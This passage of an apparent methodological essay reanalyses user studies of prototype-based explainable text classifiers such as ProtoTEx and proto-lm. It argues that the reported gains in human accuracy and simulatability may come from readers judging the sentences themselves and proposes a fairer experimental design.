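Das and colleagues report how people did with models of different accuracy, which they simulated by subsampling the responses they collected with a single model. For a model that is right 75% of the time, they drew three quarters of the responses from sentences the real model had classified correctly and one quarter from sentences it had misclassified. The second column below shows how accurate a person would be if she accepted every prediction.

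| Accuracy of the simulated model | Accepting every prediction | People with prediction and explanation | People without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 26% | 59% |
| 75% | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 84% | 59% |

Because the intermediate level mixes responses from the two extremes, it adds no new observations. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the expected accuracy of people who see its predictions and explanations is

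$$0.26\,(1-a)+0.84\,a=0.26+0.58\,a$$

This gives about 70% for $a=0.75$, close to the reported 67%. For the 20 sentences that people actually saw, where $a$ was 0.5, it gives 55%, slightly less than people achieved without help. Das and colleagues also report that people did worse with help from a model with 50% accuracy than with no help.

The formula implies that people do better with the model's help than without it once $a$ exceeds about 57%. Above about 62%, their own judgement would make the results worse than the model's alone, so they would do better still by accepting every prediction. A person working with the model would beat both the person alone and the model alone only when $a$ is between these two values.

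These thresholds are rough. People who expect a model to be wrong half the time will overrule it often, and they would presumably have followed it more if told it was right nine times out of ten. Also, the 59% covers all 20 sentences. If the sentences the model classified correctly were easier for people, some of the rise from 59% to 84% comes from easier sentences rather than better help.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because no group saw the prediction alone. People who trust a model that is always right will do well with or without examples. The examples did have some effect of their own, however. On sentences that the model got wrong, people who saw only the examples were right 38% of the time, compared with 59% for people who had no help, so the examples drew readers towards the model's mistake.

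Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations can improve on random examples, depending on the model's accuracy. But random examples are a weak baseline, since they made people 15 points less accurate than no examples did.

Readable examples don't seem to have kept people from accepting the model's errors either. Participants who saw the prediction and explanation agreed with 84% of the right predictions. They gave the correct answer for only 26% of the sentences that the model got wrong, so they agreed with up to 74% of the wrong predictions, though some of the remaining answers may have been "I have no idea". The gap between these agreement rates could be as small as 10 points, half of what Kim and colleagues found for ProtoPNet, although the two studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

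### Predicting the text model

In the second study, Das and colleagues showed people a sentence with five training sentences and asked them to predict the model's decision. People were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. The answer scale had two options for propaganda, two for not propaganda and one for "no idea", so random clicking would be right 40% of the time.

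Das and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help people predict the model, but there are two reasons for doubt. The first is that the difference is small. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 responses per condition, which would mean 30 correct answers in one group and 26 in the other. The standard error of the difference would then be about 9 percentage points, larger than the difference itself.

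The other concerns participants who said they had no idea, who made up 23.3% of those shown random examples and 8% of those shown ProtoTEx's examples. Among those who answered, about 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples and about 56% with random ones. ProtoTEx's examples therefore made people more willing to predict the model's decision but did not make their predictions more accurate.

The results also look like those of people who label the sentence themselves and assume that the model agrees. If a person's own label is right with probability $h$, that strategy predicts the model correctly with probability $h$ when the model is right and $1-h$ when it is wrong. Using the 59% from the first study for $h$ gives 59% and 41%. Das and colleagues observed 57% and 43%. Since the model was right on half the sentences, the overall rate would be

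$$\tfrac12 h+\tfrac12(1-h)=50\%$$

whatever the value of $h$. The 50% that participants scored is therefore no evidence that they used the explanations at all. The balanced set of sentences is still a strength of the study, because it exposes this strategy, while a set on which the model was mostly right would have rewarded it.

An accurate model tested on ordinary examples would do just that. For a task with two labels, if the model is right with probability $a$ and its errors are independent of the person's, she matches its output with probability

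$$ah+(1-a)(1-h)$$

If the model is right 95% of the time and a person 90%, and their errors are independent, she could predict 86% of the model's outputs from her own answers without seeing any prototypes. She would predict even more if both made mistakes on the same hard sentences.

This matters for the test that Xie and colleagues ran on proto-lm. They measured how many of the model's outputs people could reproduce on QNLI and on the film-review sentences of SST2 when shown no explanation, random prototypes, the prototypes the model had picked, or those prototypes together with the model's output. People reproduced more outputs with the model's prototypes than with random ones. But the model's prototypes also tend to share the predicted label, so a person who sees several hostile reviews can answer "negative", much as the bird participants could answer "38". When the model's output was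 also shown, people could just copy it.

Reading off a label is less useful for predicting how the model would respond if the input changed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) included tests of such predictions, known as counterfactual simulation, in its comparison of five explanation methods on text and tabular data. It found clear evidence that a method helped in very few cases, one of which was the prototype method in the counterfactual tests. This result is the best sign so far that prototypes can improve simulatability, though Das and colleagues point out that the prototype model was a variant of ProtoPNet that obtained its explanations from feature activations, much like methods applied after training. The finding may not extend to models that explain a decision by displaying whole training texts.

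Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The DisParQ study suggests the same for images, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing how much explanations help, whether the model classifies text or images.

### What a reader already knows

Most people can't name a clay-colored sparrow, but anyone who reads English can tell that "service is really slow" is a complaint. This difference between the image and text studies gives text some advantage, but it also makes the problem harder to see.

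Text has an advantage here because readers can check the model's explanation. When ProSeNet labelled the complaint about the $800 car repair positive and matched it with praise for a 24-hour shop, any reader could see that the match made no sense. A reader could also guess at the cause, since both texts are about how a business treats its customers. A person who knows nothing about birds cannot similarly tell that a wing has the wrong markings.

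But the reader could catch that error from the complaint and the label "positive" alone, without the displayed example. The example could help a developer find out what went wrong, but it is of little use to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the label. Prototypes can help her spot errors only when she is unsure of the right label, and then she is also less able to tell a good match from a bad one.

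*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this point with a reanalysis of two earlier experiments in which people worked with a model on text. It estimates how much useful information the explanations could add to what participants could do alone. Training examples and highlighted words could add a moderate amount when the task was detecting deceptive texts, which people find hard, but most kinds of explanation could add almost nothing when it was classifying sentiment. Researchers could have used the same calculation to predict, before running the sentiment experiment, that the explanations would be ineffective. Text prototype classifiers are also usually demonstrated on sentiment, so researchers have often tested their explanations on a task where explanations can add little.

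In tests of simulatability, the problem is hard to see because people can read the displayed texts. Kim and colleagues could remove the class names from a bird explanation and leave people with only the pictures. Removing the printed label from a review explanation doesn't hide the class, because the texts themselves reveal it. High scores may therefore mean only that people can tell praise from complaint.

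Fluent text can also make wrong predictions more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by large language models. The explanations made people rely more on the model, and reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones. People's average accuracy did not improve, and they took longer to decide. Prototype explanations may be less persuasive because they show real training texts instead of a composed argument, but no one seems to have compared the two.

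A fairer test of text prototypes would use a task that people find difficult and include equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. One group would see only the prediction, a second would also see the model's prototypes, and a third would see the prediction with other training texts that have the same label as the prototypes. If the second group caught more errors than the first, the prototypes would be helping. If it did no better than the third, other texts with the same label would have worked as well. To measure simulatability, the researchers could then edit each input and ask participants whether the model's answer would change, choosing edits for which the model's answer often differs from the one a reader would give.
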